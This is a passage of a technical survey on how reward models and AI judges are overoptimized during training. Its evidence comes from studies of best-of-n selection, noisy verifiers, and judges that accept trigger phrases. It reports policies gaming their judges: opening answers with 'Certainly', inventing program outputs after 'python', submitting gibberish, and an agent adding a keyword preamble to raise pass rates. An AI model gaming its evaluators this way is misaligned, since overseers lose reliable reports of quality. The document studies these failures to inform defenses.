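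A KL limit protects against some of the flips that a search finds. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used a gradient-guided search to find token sequences that a reward model called Starling scored highly. The best one was so unnatural that their starting policy, Llama 2-chat, gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence just 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats away from the original and would gain less than 0.03 points of reward. The sequence still counts against the judge's worst-case invariance, but a policy under any ordinary KL limit cannot make it common. A fluent wrong answer that the policy already gives one time in a thousand is far more dangerous, although a search of the judge's weak points might rank it lower.

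### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-$n$ selection needs no training, so its effect on rare answers is easy to calculate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute its KL divergence from the starting policy as

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) later showed that this formula is an upper bound, and that the exact value can level off while the formula keeps growing.

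For $n = 1{,}000$ the formula gives 5.9 nats. If $p = 0.1\%$, the chance that at least one of the thousand candidates is a wrong answer the judge accepts is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

A reward model that scores such answers above all others would return one for 63% of prompts, while the binary KL bound at 5.9 nats allows 90%. The difference is larger for smaller $n$. With 40 candidates, the most that Zhang and colleagues tried, the KL is at most 2.7 nats and the bound allows 49%, but the true maximum is 3.9%. Selection can multiply the probability of any kind of answer by at most $n$, so for best-of-$n$ the number of candidates gives a better guarantee than the KL. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy produced by the previous one.

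An accept-or-reject judge behaves differently from a reward model, because it can't rank one accepted answer above another. If the system picks at random among the accepted candidates, wrong answers have to compete with right ones. Let $c$ be the share of the starting policy's answers that are right and accepted. The wrong share of all accepted answers is then

$$\frac{p}{p+c}.$$

On an easy question with $c = 50\%$ and $p = 0.1\%$, only 0.2% of accepted answers are wrong, and increasing $n$ doesn't raise that share. With the same judge and the same $p$, half of the accepted answers are wrong on a hard question where right answers are as rare as wrongly accepted ones. Best-of-1,000 would then find an accepted answer for 86% of such prompts and return a wrong one for 43%. A flip rate averaged over easy and hard questions doesn't show how often rewarded answers are wrong on the hard ones, which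 are often the questions the training is for.

Wahi works through a slightly more complex case with five possible outputs. Their starting probabilities are 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%. Their true rewards are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, but the scorer gives them 0, 0.45, 0.8, 0.92 and 1. These scores are close to the true rewards for the three most common outputs but far too high for the two rarest. Best-of-$n$ gives the following results, calculated exactly from these values.

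| Candidates, $n$ | Rarest output chosen (%) | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 39.4 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 99.3 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Selecting from eight candidates more than doubles the true reward, because the scorer's mistakes still have little effect. With a hundred candidates, the average selected answer is slightly worse than with no selection, although the scorer rates it at 0.95. A developer who stopped at eight would consider the scorer a success, and could not tell from the scores where further selection starts to lower the true reward.

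Wahi also tries a second scorer, which overrates the most common output instead of the rarest ones. With that scorer, selection lowers the true reward from the start, so common errors can be harmful too.

### A small average error and a large regret

With a single candidate, the average score in the table differs from the average true reward by less than 0.01. A developer who compared the two averages on ordinary samples would have judged the scorer almost perfect. Even the root-mean-square error, in which overestimates and underestimates don't cancel, is only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

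Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general result of this kind. They fix a prompt and a starting policy $\pi_0$, and measure a reward model by its mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on that policy's answers. They then ask about regret, which is how much true reward the chosen answer loses compared with a better policy $\pi^*$. The result depends on how rarely the starting policy gives the better policy's answers:

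$$C^* = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

If $\pi^*$ always gives one particular answer that $\pi_0$ gives once in a thousand tries, $C^*$ is 1,000. For every method of choosing an answer, and for every attainable value of $C^*$ from 16 upwards, there is a true reward and a reward model with error $\varepsilon^2$ such that some policy with coverage no worse than $C^*$ beats the method by at least

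$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C^*\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

An accept-or-reject judge that is wrong about one answer in a thousand has $\varepsilon^2 = 0.001$. With $C^* = 1{,}000$, the regret can be 0.25, a quarter of the scale. This is possible because, if the best answers make up a thousandth of what the starting policy produces, a judge can be wrong about all of them and still have an average error of 0.1%.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it proves that such a judge can exist but not that real judges are like it. It also covers only methods that sample from the starting policy, look up the samples' probabilities and score them with the reward model, with no way to check the true reward. But it does show that a low average error does not guarantee low regret, however much computation the method uses.

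Huang and colleagues show that best-of-$n$, with the right $n$, does as well as any method if no answer is more than a fixed number of times as probable under the better policy as under the starting policy. If this holds only on average, best-of-$n$ can fall short. Past some threshold, more candidates make the result worse. In their experiment with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with $n$ and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising.

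Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, take a more favourable view of best-of-$n$. They argue that a numerical true reward may not exist for open-ended answers, and that developers usually care about the win rate, meaning how often people prefer one policy's answers to another's. If the reward model seldom ranks two ordinary samples differently from the true preference, best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal for win rate. This result helps explain why a simple method works well in practice. But it isn't enough to defend premise 2, because reward hacking still appears when $n$ is too large, and choosing $n$ well requires some evidence of quality besides the judge's scores.

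### What regularization changes

Developers often subtract a penalty of $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. If training reaches the exact optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, optimizing under the penalty multiplies the odds of an accepted answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the policy can't answer a question correctly but 0.1% of its attempts fool the judge, the share of wrongly accepted answers rises to 0.7% at $\beta = 0.5$, 13% at $\beta = 0.2$, and 96% at $\beta = 0.1$. A strong penalty can therefore keep rare mistakes rare, but it equally limits learning from a right answer that the policy finds once in a thousand attempts, because the calculation is the same. The penalty also leaves the ratio of wrong to right among accepted answers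 unchanged.

The KL penalty can fail more completely when a judge's scores are unbounded. Kwa and colleagues show that if the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme overestimates are rare but not exponentially rare, the policy can reach any average reward by putting slightly more probability on answers with enormous errors. Its KL stays close to zero, and true quality does not improve. This cannot happen with accept-or-reject verdicts or grades from 1 to 5, because they are bounded. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined also seemed to have light-tailed errors. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality itself is light-tailed and has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty improves answers without limit. Kwa and colleagues think real errors are probably not independent of true quality.

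Boundedness also limits how much damage a small movement can do. Wahi uses Pinsker's inequality to show that if the judge's error varies over a range of width $M$, its average can change by at most $M\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the width is at most 2, so 0.02 nats can change the average error by up to 0.2. The binary bound is much tighter when wrong acceptances start out rare. If they start at $p = 0.1\%$, 0.02 nats can raise them to at most about 1.2%.

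Huang and colleagues use a different penalty, based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the square of the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. Raising a wrong answer from 0.1% to 50% incurs a penalty of at least 249 units, and raising one from 0.01% incurs at least ten times as much. The corresponding KL penalties were 2.8 and 3.9 nats. The χ² penalty is therefore much harsher on very rare answers, and Huang and colleagues prove that their method stops getting worse as $n$ grows. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) applies the same penalty to training on preference data. The lower bound on regret still applies, because no penalty can supply information that the judge lacks. Sriraman and Block dispute this remedy too, proving that it can be arbitrarily worse than their own variant when the measure is win rate. Their variant also penalizes unlikely answers and doesn't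 degrade with $n$.

### Overoptimization in experiments

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured what happens as optimization pressure grows, in an experiment that most later work starts from. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They labeled 100,000 comparisons with these scores, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and optimized a policy against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold scores first rose and then fell.

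With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two formulas fitted the change in gold score, one for best-of-$n$ and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, unrelated to the penalty above. In the first formula, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. In the second, it falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed its predictions with 60,000.

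Larger reward models and more labels postponed the decline. A larger policy started with a higher gold score, but the score peaked at almost the same KL. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so the researchers advise against using KL to compare the two methods. In their setup, a KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping earlier, though they suspected that this depended on the training settings.

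The curve is evidence that premise 2 can fail with ordinary reward models and no deliberate attack, but not every judge would produce this curve. Wahi points out that a judge that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so more selection does no harm. The gold model was also only a stand-in for human judgment. Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating to more capable policies, because the ones they tested were too weak to manipulate their judges on purpose.

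*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fit these methods, although a simple quadratic in $d$ fit about as well. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), giving an evaluator more capacity to reason does not necessarily make it more robust to overoptimization.

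Aouad and colleagues filled a gap that the original study had left, the effect of the amount of preference data. In their model the achievable gain grows like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL budget. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, further movement brings no benefit and risks overoptimization. They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-$n$ with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest reward model the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, while growth in proportion to $\sqrt M$ explained 80.3%. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the square root itself is less certain than the slow growth.

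The slow growth is the important part for a developer. In the formula, using five hundred times as many comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40% and supports a KL budget about twice as large. More data makes a judge safe for somewhat more optimization, but not for an unlimited amount. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested this with human preferences or with a policy in training.

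### Selection that favours the judge's wording

Editing a prompt can also make rare wording common, without changing any model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running self-improving agents, most of which reviewed contracts and legal documents. A language model proposed changes to an agent's instructions, the agent worked through a set of test cases, and a program kept the changes that didn't lower the pass rate. The pass rate depended partly on an AI judge, which compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers.

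The judge gave great weight to certain standard terms. It had once failed an agent for omitting one expected phrase, even though the agent had flagged the right clause for a valid reason. The model that proposed the changes then rewrote the instructions so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects stayed the same.

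In this loop, a single accepted edit made a change that might take reinforcement learning many steps. If the agent would have written such a preamble in one explanation out of a million, writing it every time is a KL divergence of 13.8 nats. Limiting the length of the edit would not have prevented this, because a one-line instruction can change every answer that follows. A test that sampled paraphrases of the agent's earlier explanations would probably have contained no such preamble.

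The figures deserve some caution. They come from single runs on one company's models, and outsiders cannot repeat them because the systems are internal. Each suite in which a judge compared explanations had at most 19 cases. No single number of cases up to 19 can give both 23.1% and 80.0%, so either the number of graded explanations changed between the two measurements or the figures combine several suites. The size of the jump is therefore uncertain, but its direction is easier to believe because Wahi could trace the jump to a specific edit and saw no matching gain in precision.

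## Which flips change what a policy learns

An invariance rate counts flips without recording whether each verdict changed from rejection to acceptance or the reverse, or whether the flips have anything in common. Premise 3 of the argument for a safe reward is that the remaining flips act like random noise. If so, neither detail would matter much in training.

When an accept-or-reject judge gives different verdicts on two equally good versions of an answer, one verdict must be wrong. The judge has either accepted a wrong answer (a false positive) or rejected a right one (a false negative). *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right, so all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted. A systematic error depends on some other property of the question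 or answer, such as a keyword or format, and a policy may learn to produce or avoid that property.

### Random errors shrink the reward gap

Suppose a judge makes only random errors. It accepts a share FPR of wrong answers and rejects a share FNR, the false-negative rate, of right ones. A right answer then earns $1-\mathrm{FNR}$ on average and a wrong one earns FPR. The gap between them is

$$(1-\mathrm{FNR}) - \mathrm{FPR} = 1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR}.$$

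Statisticians call this number Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often. With an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong answers earn 0.1, so Youden's J is 0.7.

In a large group with mean reward $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the average GRPO advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong answers by

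$$\frac{(1-\mathrm{FNR})-m}{s} - \frac{\mathrm{FPR}-m}{s} = \frac{1-\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FNR}}{s}.$$

As long as Youden's J is positive, right answers therefore become more likely relative to wrong ones. If the judge accepts a wrong answer by chance, it will probably reject the next one like it, so over many groups the mistakes cancel out while the advantage of right answers accumulates. Premise 3 relies on this reasoning.

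*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) gives an equation for how the share of wrong answers changes during training. If Youden's J is positive, the share falls towards zero, and noise only affects how long this takes. If J is zero, the policy drifts, and if J is negative, the share rises towards one. Halving a positive J roughly doubles the number of training steps needed. The slowdown gets worse late in training because noise also raises $s$. With an FPR and FNR of 25% each, the equation gives half the normal speed when half the policy's answers are right, but only a third when 90% are.

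To test this, Rad and colleagues randomly flipped the verdicts of a program that checks Python code with unit tests. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, for 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| FPR (%) | FNR (%) | Youden's J | Solved after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8 |
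| 20 | 10 | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 0 | 70 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 13.4 |
| 60 | 50 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The results follow the order of Youden's J, and the policy lost nearly all its ability when J was slightly negative. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one. They also had no KL penalty. With a penalty, the same theory predicts that a noisier judge leaves the policy at a lower final accuracy, because the reward pushes the policy less while the penalty keeps pulling it back.

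In the two settings with a Youden's J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The formula for the advantage suggests why. At the start, about 87% of answers were wrong, so the high-FPR judge accepted about 74% of all answers and the high-FNR judge only about 4%. The standard deviations of their verdicts are 0.44 and 0.19, which makes the advantage of right answers more than twice as large under the high-FNR judge. By the same formula, false negatives would do more harm once most answers are right, so the result doesn't hold for random errors in general.

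### How much noise a policy tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on simple Python problems with three unit tests each. With a set probability, they inverted every test result for a whole group of answers. Without noise, the policy's average score late in training was 0.890. The score stayed within 1 point of that at the noise rates they tried up to 20%, but was 2 points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40%. The 95% interval for the effect of 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the result is encouraging but does not establish a safe level of noise.

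Inverting a whole group is also unusually mild noise. It reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so if it happens with probability $p$, the expected advantage is $1-2p$ times the correct one. An AI judge usually grades each answer separately. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the results of individual answers at a rate of 10%, Qwen3 8B finished at 0.863, compared with 0.883 when they inverted whole groups and 0.884 without noise. GLM4 9B finished at 0.835 instead of 0.884. These figures come from only two runs and one run, respectively. They also drew new noise each time a problem appeared, so their controlled experiments do not cover a judge that keeps making the same errors on the same problems.

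The study also tested two AI judges that read the code and predicted whether it would pass each test. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for training on the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652 by the end, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90% of the passes, but fewer of the smaller judge's acceptances were correct. The study ran each judge only once and does not identify what the policy exploited. Still, random errors with a positive Youden's J should slow a policy's learning, not make the policy worse.

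*Checking the Checkers* compares 58 studies of such errors and finds that tolerance depends on the model. In one mathematics experiment, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final accuracy from 75.9% to only 72.0%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, even though a Youden's J of 0.4 should at worst make learning slow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the evidence that policies tolerate random noise comes mostly from one model family.

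### Errors that repeat

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute that training is robust to noise. Earlier researchers had trained a model on supposedly wrong answer keys with little drop in performance, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those keys were right. They removed the correct keys and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on wrong ones, taken from the model's own mistakes. It scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than with correct keys, and no better than when it was rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. Making even 10% of the keys wrong lowered the score by 1.5 points on average, and the drop grew steadily as the share of wrong keys rose.

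Their second experiment used mistakes that people had made. They found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 sampled training examples for writing database queries. Training on the corrected examples instead of the originals raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five models.

These results do not contradict those of Plesner and colleagues, because the errors are of a different kind, as *Checking the Checkers* also concludes. A wrong key produces the same mistake every time the question comes up. If the judge rejects all right answers to a question, the FNR for that question is 100% and Youden's J is minus the FPR. Training then pushes the policy towards the wrong answer in the key, even if Youden's J is well above zero over the whole dataset. The wrong keys also matched mistakes the model already tended to make, so its average reward was about two and a half times as high as with correct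 keys.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a positive Youden's J for every kind of answer may not be enough for training to improve a policy. In one experiment, a mathematics checker had an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 5% for answers in usual formats (J = 0.75) and 45% for riskier formats such as decimals (J = 0.35). A fixed calculation on the text decided each error, so the same answer to the same question always got the same verdict. The average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on six benchmarks fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after it. The experiment was designed to test a correction for noise and did not isolate the cause of the fall, but it shows that a judge with no repeat noise can still be a harmful reward.

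### Delay, plateau and collapse

In May 2026, Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors directly. They used decimal addition and subtraction, as in "332.419 - 993.538 + 740.756 = ?", because a program can check every answer exactly. They built chosen errors into the program and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new questions with four answers each. They ran the correct program alongside the faulty one to track both the reward and the true accuracy.

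The random errors were false positives or false negatives at a rate of 20% or 50%. One systematic false negative was rejecting correct answers that contained a common marker for formulas. One systematic false positive was accepting any answer close enough to the correct number, and others were accepting any answer that contained a particular word. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent on 500 new questions.

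| Judge used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Correct | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random false positives, 50% | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Random false negatives, 50% | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers with the formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
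| Accepts answers with "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues describe three harmful outcomes. In a delay, the policy learns more slowly but reaches about the same accuracy. In a plateau, it stops improving too early. In a collapse, its accuracy falls, and in these experiments it fell to almost nothing. Random errors and systematic false negatives caused delays, although with 50% random false negatives OLMo3-7B still finished 13.5 points behind. Systematic false positives caused plateaus or collapse.

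Training rewards a policy for avoiding false negatives. In the most extreme test, the judge rejected every right answer written in English, so the false negative rate was close to 100% at first. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3-7B learned to repeat English words in a way that confused the language detector. Once the judge stopped rejecting their right answers, both models learned to do the sums. A policy can only recover like this if it can avoid whatever triggers the rejection. If the judge rejected every answer on one subject, for example, the policy would learn nothing about that subject.

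False positives create the opposite incentive, because they reward the policy for wrong answers that the judge accepts. When the judge accepted approximate answers, the FPR rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every answer in a group then earned the same reward, so learning stopped. Youden's J had fallen to about zero because the policy had changed, even though the judge still applied the same rule.

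The two trigger words led to very different results. With "Certainly", the policies began their responses with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. Qwen3-1.7B gave a right answer only 64.3% of the time, but it found one within 16 attempts on 90.0% of questions, almost as many as after training with the correct judge (91.0%), so it could still solve most questions but had not learned to do so reliably. With "python", the policies learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. In one example, the program was set up to compute the right sum, 79.637, but the policy wrote −33.054 as its output. Qwen3-1.7B found a right answer within 16 attempts on only 4.0% of questions.

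### Conditional advantage

The judge's rule was equally simple for both words, so the difference must lie in what tends to accompany them. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t} A^*(y).$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that answer $y$ would get from a correct judge. For example, in a group of eight with four right answers, each right answer would get an advantage of 0.94 and each wrong one −0.94. If the trigger appears in one right and two wrong answers, its conditional advantage in that group is about −0.31. A positive conditional advantage means answers with the trigger tend to be better than average.

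To test whether this predicts the outcome, they trained OLMo3-7B about 60 times, each time with a judge that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Before training, each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's answers.

| Phrase | Share of answers at the start (%) | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1 | 0.27 | 68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1 | 0.21 | 72 |
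| "let me verify" | 5.9 | −0.14 | 89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8 | −0.13 | 2 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage generally led to a plateau, whether they were common or rare at the start. They spread along with correct reasoning until the judge accepted almost everything. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common at the start, but usually did no harm if rare. The policy rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeatedly copying its instructions without giving an answer.

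Every answer with "let me verify" earned a reward, yet the phrase did no harm, probably because right answers earned the same reward without it. As the policy got better at the sums, the phrase became less of an advantage, and it disappeared before it could spread. On a task that the policy could not learn, the phrase would keep its advantage. The experiment also provides little evidence about triggers that start out in fewer than 5% of answers, which are the ones an ordinary invariance test is most likely to miss.

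An FPR measured before training would not have predicted which judges did the most harm. Egashira and colleagues showed this by halving the range of approximate answers that the judge accepted, so that it accepted errors on only one side of the correct number. This lowered the initial FPR and raised Youden's J, but the policies ended up less accurate, especially OLMo3-7B.

Suppose, for example, that the correct answer is 100 and the policy is usually off by up to 5 in either direction. If the judge accepts anything from 90 to 110, it accepts all these answers, so shifting them would not increase the policy's reward. If the judge accepts only 100 to 110, it rejects about half of them. The policy can then get all its answers accepted by centering them on 105, but nearly all of them will be too high.

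The harm also depends on how consistently the judge makes the mistake. When the word "python" made the judge accept an answer only 80% of the time, training slowed greatly but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the policies did not exploit the word at all. A developer who removes a judge's repeat noise might therefore make a harmful flaw easier to exploit, because the trigger would work every time.

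Egashira and colleagues got similar results with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a larger model, OLMo3-32B. But all their errors were artificial, and the task was arithmetic. *Checking the Checkers* reports mixed results with natural errors. In one case, an AI judge tended to accept generic openings, and the policy learned to output "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. In another, incomplete unit tests accepted some wrong programs, but the policy did not learn to produce more of them over 800 steps. A systematic false positive is therefore dangerous only if the policy can find its trigger and reproduce it.

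### Two judges with the same invariance rate

Suppose two hypothetical judges both keep their verdict on 98% of rewrites. The first makes random errors in 1% of its verdicts, regardless of the answer, so its verdicts on two equivalent answers disagree about 2% of the time. The second makes only one kind of error, which is to accept wrong answers that open with "Great question!". In the test, half the answers are wrong and 4% of the rewrites add this opening, so 2% of its verdicts also flip.

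Suppose a policy answers 20% of questions correctly and sometimes uses the opening. With the random judge, style doesn't affect the reward, and the policy learns slightly more slowly than with a perfect judge. With the flattered judge, an answer without the opening gets a reward of 0.2 on average, and one with it gets 1. If the policy starts using the opening every time, the judge accepts every answer and the reward no longer depends on quality. The policy may then stop improving, as with "Certainly". If the opening tends to occur with careless answers, the policy may get worse, as with "python".

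A third judge might have the opposite bias and reject any answer with the opening. It would flip on 2% of the same rewrites, but the policy could avoid these rejections by dropping the opening.

| Judge | Flips in the test | Youden's J in the test | Youden's J once the policy has adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes random errors | 2%, half of them upward | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Accepts anything with the opening | 2%, all upward | 0.96 | 0 |
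| Rejects anything with the opening | 2%, all downward | 0.96 | 1 |

Neither the invariance rate nor Youden's J at the start of training distinguishes a judge that can ruin a training run from one whose errors the policy can easily avoid. Subtracting repeat noise helps when the random judge's errors change from call to call, because it brings that judge's excess flip rate to zero, but not when the errors are fixed for each exact wording, as in the experiment by Cai and colleagues.

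A tester can learn more by recording the direction of each flip and the kind of rewrite that caused it, but this takes a larger sample than measuring the average flip rate. In a test with 200 pairs, a flip rate of 2% yields about four flips. Even if the judge made only random errors, all four would be upward one time in 16.

How much harm a judge does depends on exposure as well as on its pattern of upward flips. Exposure takes into account how often the policy produces the trigger. Egashira and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. It never wrote "python" during training, so the judge's worst flaw had no effect on it. When the trigger was "Certainly", the model stopped improving at a much lower accuracy than the other models did.

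## Which of a judge's flaws a policy finds first

Under GRPO, a policy learns only from answers it has just written itself, so a flaw in the judge that the policy never triggers has no effect on training. Even if a developer's search finds a wrong answer that the judge accepts, a policy won't necessarily learn to give that answer.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a case in which testing the judge alone poorly predicted what happened in training. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems and let an AI judge reconsider answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. They tried two judges, a small general-purpose model and a version of it they had fine-tuned for judging. In a separate test, they gave both judges empty or nonsensical answers. The general-purpose judge accepted 24% of symbol-only answers and 21% of random text, yet the policy showed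 no sign of exploiting it. The fine-tuned judge accepted 30% of symbol-only answers and 11% of random text, and the policy began to exploit it after about 450 training iterations, mostly with single symbols and gibberish.

The test's acceptance rates don't explain which flaw the policy settled on either. Of the six kinds of answer in the main results, the fine-tuned judge accepted gibberish least often. It most often accepted answers that merely claimed authority (35%), but the policy did not settle on those. The researchers suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit the general-purpose judge. Lyu and colleagues propose a more specific explanation, which also accounts for the order in which a policy finds several flaws.

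### Propensity and exposure

A policy's propensity for a kind of answer is the share of its responses that are of that kind. For a kind of wrong answer, multiplying the propensity by the judge's FPR on that kind gives the exposure, the share of all responses that are of this kind and earn an undeserved reward. With $N$ responses per training step, the expected number of such rewards per step is

$$N \times \text{propensity} \times \mathrm{FPR}.$$

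Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step, as in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, and sometimes gives three kinds of worthless answer.

| Kind | Propensity (%) | FPR (%) | Responses per step | Wrongly rewarded per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 20 | 10.2 | 2.0 |
| B | 2.0 | 60 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| C | 0.3 | 90 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Lyu and colleagues predict that the policy will exploit flaw B first, because B earns the most rewards. C would look most worrying to someone who tested only the judge, and A to someone who read only the policy's answers.

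A simple model shows why a head start matters so much. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) points out that under GRPO the expected reinforcement of a token is proportional to the token's current probability, since the policy has to sample it first. Suppose the same holds for a whole kind of answer with probability $p$, so that

$$\frac{d\log p}{dt} = c\,\mathrm{FPR}\,p$$

for some constant $c$. Starting from $p_0$, the time until the answer becomes common is then about

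$$t \approx \frac{1}{c\,\mathrm{FPR}\,p_0},$$

which is inversely proportional to the exposure. Half of that time passes before the probability has even doubled, so the policy's answers look harmless for a long while and then change quickly. An answer that starts out ten times rarer takes ten times as long to spread, although the KL divergence needed to make it common grows only with the logarithm of its rarity.

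### Raising the propensity on purpose

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds of empty or unsupported answer. Thirteen come from *From Accuracy to Robustness* and one from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Some contain only symbols or random characters. Others contain a claim that the answer is correct with no answer given, an instruction to the judge, or an introduction to reasoning with no reasoning after it. None contains a solution, so a judge that accepts any of them is always wrong.

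To measure FPRs, the researchers fixed one typical wording for each kind (fresh random text for gibberish) and showed it to seven judges as the answer to each of 471 problems. One judge accepted each wording on at most 0.4% of the problems, while another accepted one wording on 85% and almost never accepted the others. The FPR of an exact wording could also differ from the average for its kind by up to 67 percentage points.

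A false positive rate (FPR) also depends on the judge's prompt. When Zhao and colleagues gave ten such answers to Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, it accepted them on an average of 79% of competition mathematics problems. The rate fell to 3% when they removed the question from the prompt and left only the reference answer and the response. Lyu and colleagues therefore used the same prompts and settings in the test as in training.

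Their policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the small model that never wrote one of the trigger words in the experiments of Egashira and colleagues. It rarely gives empty answers on its own, so the researchers raised its propensity by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, after replacing some of them with empty answers. Each kind of empty answer made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They trained three versions of the policy and rotated these shares so that every kind had each share once. This design separates propensity from FPR, which might rise together in an ordinary model, for example if the judge tends to accept a format that the policy also tends to use.

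They then measured the propensities by sampling each version 4,000 times on hard problems and 4,000 times on easy ones. The original policy had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts and each easy one five to seven times.

The main experiment had 36 training runs. Twenty-four covered every combination of four judges, both levels of difficulty and all three versions of the policy. Another nine tested three further judges on hard problems, and three used a policy without seeded answers. Every ten steps, the researchers sampled 200 answers, each to a different problem. They counted a kind as exploited once its wrongly accepted answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two checks in a row.

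### Exposure against the judge's error rate

Policies exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first kind of flaw they exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That kind had the highest FPR in only six of these runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five, it had neither the highest FPR nor the highest propensity, like kind B in the example.

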